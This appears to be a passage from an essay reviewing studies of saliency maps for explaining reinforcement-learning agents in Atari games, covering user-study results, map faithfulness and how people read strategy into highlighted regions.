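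| Measure | Random clips, without and with maps | p | Selected clips, without and with maps | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for choosing important objects | 1.50, 0.73 | 0.965 | 2.50, 2.55 | 0.514 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54%, 65% | 0.062 | 70%, 71% | 0.307 |
| Satisfaction in the strategy task, out of 5 | 3.17, 3.12 | 0.677 | 3.63, 3.52 | 0.710 |

Adding maps made no significant difference to any of these measures. Without maps, better clips raised the object score from 1.50 to 2.50 (p = 0.008) and correct choices from 54% to 70% (p = 0.014). Guessing would give 50% correct, so people who saw only random clips learned almost nothing about which agent was better. The maps may have helped them a little, but added nothing when the clips were informative.

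With random clips, the maps may have made people worse at identifying the important objects. The object score fell from 1.50 to 0.73, which deserves more attention than it gets in the study. The p-value of 0.965 comes from a test of whether maps raised the score. A test of whether they lowered it would have given roughly 0.035, and a test for a change in either direction roughly 0.07. This evidence is about as strong as the evidence for the improvement from 54% to 65%.

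The other encouraging result is that, with selected clips, the average score for written descriptions rose from 1.50 to 2.13 when people also saw maps (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from participants who wrote that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. This answer earned a point for all three agents under the marking scheme, which two of the researchers wrote before the study. But the LRP maps highlighted the same area, so a participant could earn the point just by describing the green patch. The higher score is therefore some evidence that people understood the maps, but it isn't evidence that the maps correctly showed what the agents relied on.

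The participants' conclusion also depended on the propagation rule. The researchers used their selective argmax rule, which concentrated relevance near Pac-Man. In an example frame, the α1β0 rule spread relevance over nearly every object in the maze. People who saw α1β0 maps of the same agents might well have reported that the agents were watching the whole board.

Huber and colleagues checked the faithfulness of their maps separately, with a randomised-weight test on 1,000 game states. The maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those of the dense layers, so they hardly distinguished between actions. This could be because the argmax rule applied only between convolutional layers, while the dense layers used α1β0, which tends to lose information from later layers. A viewer could therefore have learned little from a map about why Pac-Man turned left instead of right, which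 Huber and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the weak results.

It also casts doubt on one of the researchers' inferences. The maps did not help people recognise the agents' different goals, and the researchers take this as a sign that the agents were not paying direct attention to objects such as power pills. That follows only if the maps would have marked the pills for agents that depended on them.

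Fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the strategy task mentioned the green highlighting, and the share was even lower when they compared agents. One participant wanted the green area to be bigger, and another mentioned a learning curve. Among the 17 people with a background in AI whose comparisons counted, the two groups that saw maps averaged 2.25 and 2.5 correct choices out of three, against 1.6 for the group that saw selected clips without maps. But each group had only four or five people, so one changed answer would shift an average by at least 0.2.

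### Maps and predicted rewards

To understand an agent, people may need to know what rewards it predicts as well as which parts of the screen affect its decisions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this by scoring how well 124 people who were not AI experts understood an agent in a simple real-time strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's predictions of different types of future reward, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the control group.

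This fits the idea that the two displays complement each other. A map can mark an enemy base without indicating whether the agent expects to gain or lose by approaching it, and the bars add that prediction. But the result doesn't show that both displays together work better than either one alone. If the combined group just reached significance and the map group just missed it, the difference between them could be tiny.

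An earlier experiment had already found no advantage for maps by themselves. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants tried to predict the behaviour of a Pac-Man agent from object saliency maps or plain screenshots. They could match the maps to the right game scenes, but they predicted the agent's behaviour equally well with either kind of picture. Many moves in Pac-Man are easy to guess from the positions of the dots and ghosts, so a map can add little. The paper suggests testing maps on scenes where a screenshot is not enough.

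### Stories about intention

People who can guess an agent's move from a screenshot can usually also suggest a purpose for it. The Pac-Man agent in that experiment did not know the rules and had only learned to maximise reward. But the paper notes that when an agent's choices match a person's own, people can attribute "teleological causes", or purposes, to them. One of Huber and colleagues' participants wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" Another wrote that the agent seemed to attend to the area directly in front of it and to its sides. The comment about attention is close to what a map can show, but the one about desire could only have come from watching the agent move.

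Two Pac-Man agents could both move right while the maps of their Q-values highlight a ghost on the left. The first moves right because of the ghost, while the second is heading for a power pill on the right, and the ghost affects its estimate of future points but not its choice of direction. The explanation "It is running away from the ghost" fits both videos and both maps but is true only of the first agent. Removing the ghost would distinguish the two, because the second agent would still go right.

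Researchers also use saliency maps to support stories about an agent's strategy. When Greydanus and colleagues first watched their Pong agent without maps, they thought it was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. After seeing maps that highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, they decided that it had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. The second explanation may be better, but the highlighted paddle is consistent with both, since an agent that lures its opponent also has to position its paddle. In the racing game Enduro, their maps of a weak agent highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car. The paper's main text treats the mountains as a distraction, while a figure caption suggests that the agent used them to navigate. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* found that explanations based on saliency maps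 are often unfalsifiable.

People draw opposite conclusions from how widely a map's highlights are spread. In pilot studies by Huber and colleagues, some participants thought an agent was good when its highlights were spread widely, because it seemed to be considering more information. The researchers thought the highlights were spread widely because the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. Pandev, however, saw broad coverage as a strength of the CoinRun agents trained with curiosity. Someone comparing checkpoints could therefore interpret a map that narrows during training as growing skill or as a loss of awareness, depending on what they already believe about good play.

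### Knowing what the agent should not use

In Breakout, a strong highlight on the planted hint pixels is a warning whatever the agent does next, because those pixels have no legitimate role in the game. Interpreting the highlight this way requires no assumptions about the agent's intentions. The ball, however, matters to almost any competent agent, and some maps of the agents with real hints highlighted both the ball and the hint pixels.

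Suppose that half of a group of agents rely on a planted cue, and that the maps highlight the cue for 90% of those agents and 10% of the others. If an agent's map highlights the cue, the probability that the agent relies on it rises from 50% to 90%. If the maps highlight the ball for 90% of both kinds of agent, seeing the ball highlighted provides no information about whether an agent relies on the cue. The probability stays at 50%, even though the map may look just as clear and much more reassuring.

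The benefit depends on how often the method raises false alarms and how often it misses cues. In Helmboldt's thesis, the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest for a weak Breakout agent always formed a strip along the top of the frame. Someone checking for hint pixels there could have concluded that the agent was cheating, even though the game had no hints. If the maps highlighted the cue for only half of the agents that relied on it, an agent without a highlight would still have about a 36% chance of relying on it.

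Outside such experiments, the reader needs another reason to treat an object as irrelevant. The lives display in Breakout should not normally affect which way the paddle moves, so a highlight there on a map of the difference between two actions is worth investigating. The opponent's paddle in Pong is harder to dismiss, because a good player may have reasons to watch it.

A planted cue could also test whether maps correctly show when a change happened during training. An experimenter could train an agent with hint pixels that are random for the first 2 million frames and informative after that, saving checkpoints throughout. Scrambling the hints at each checkpoint would show when the agent's play began to depend on them. If the hint pixels became prominent on the maps well before or after that point, the maps would give the wrong timing, even if they looked right at the end of training.
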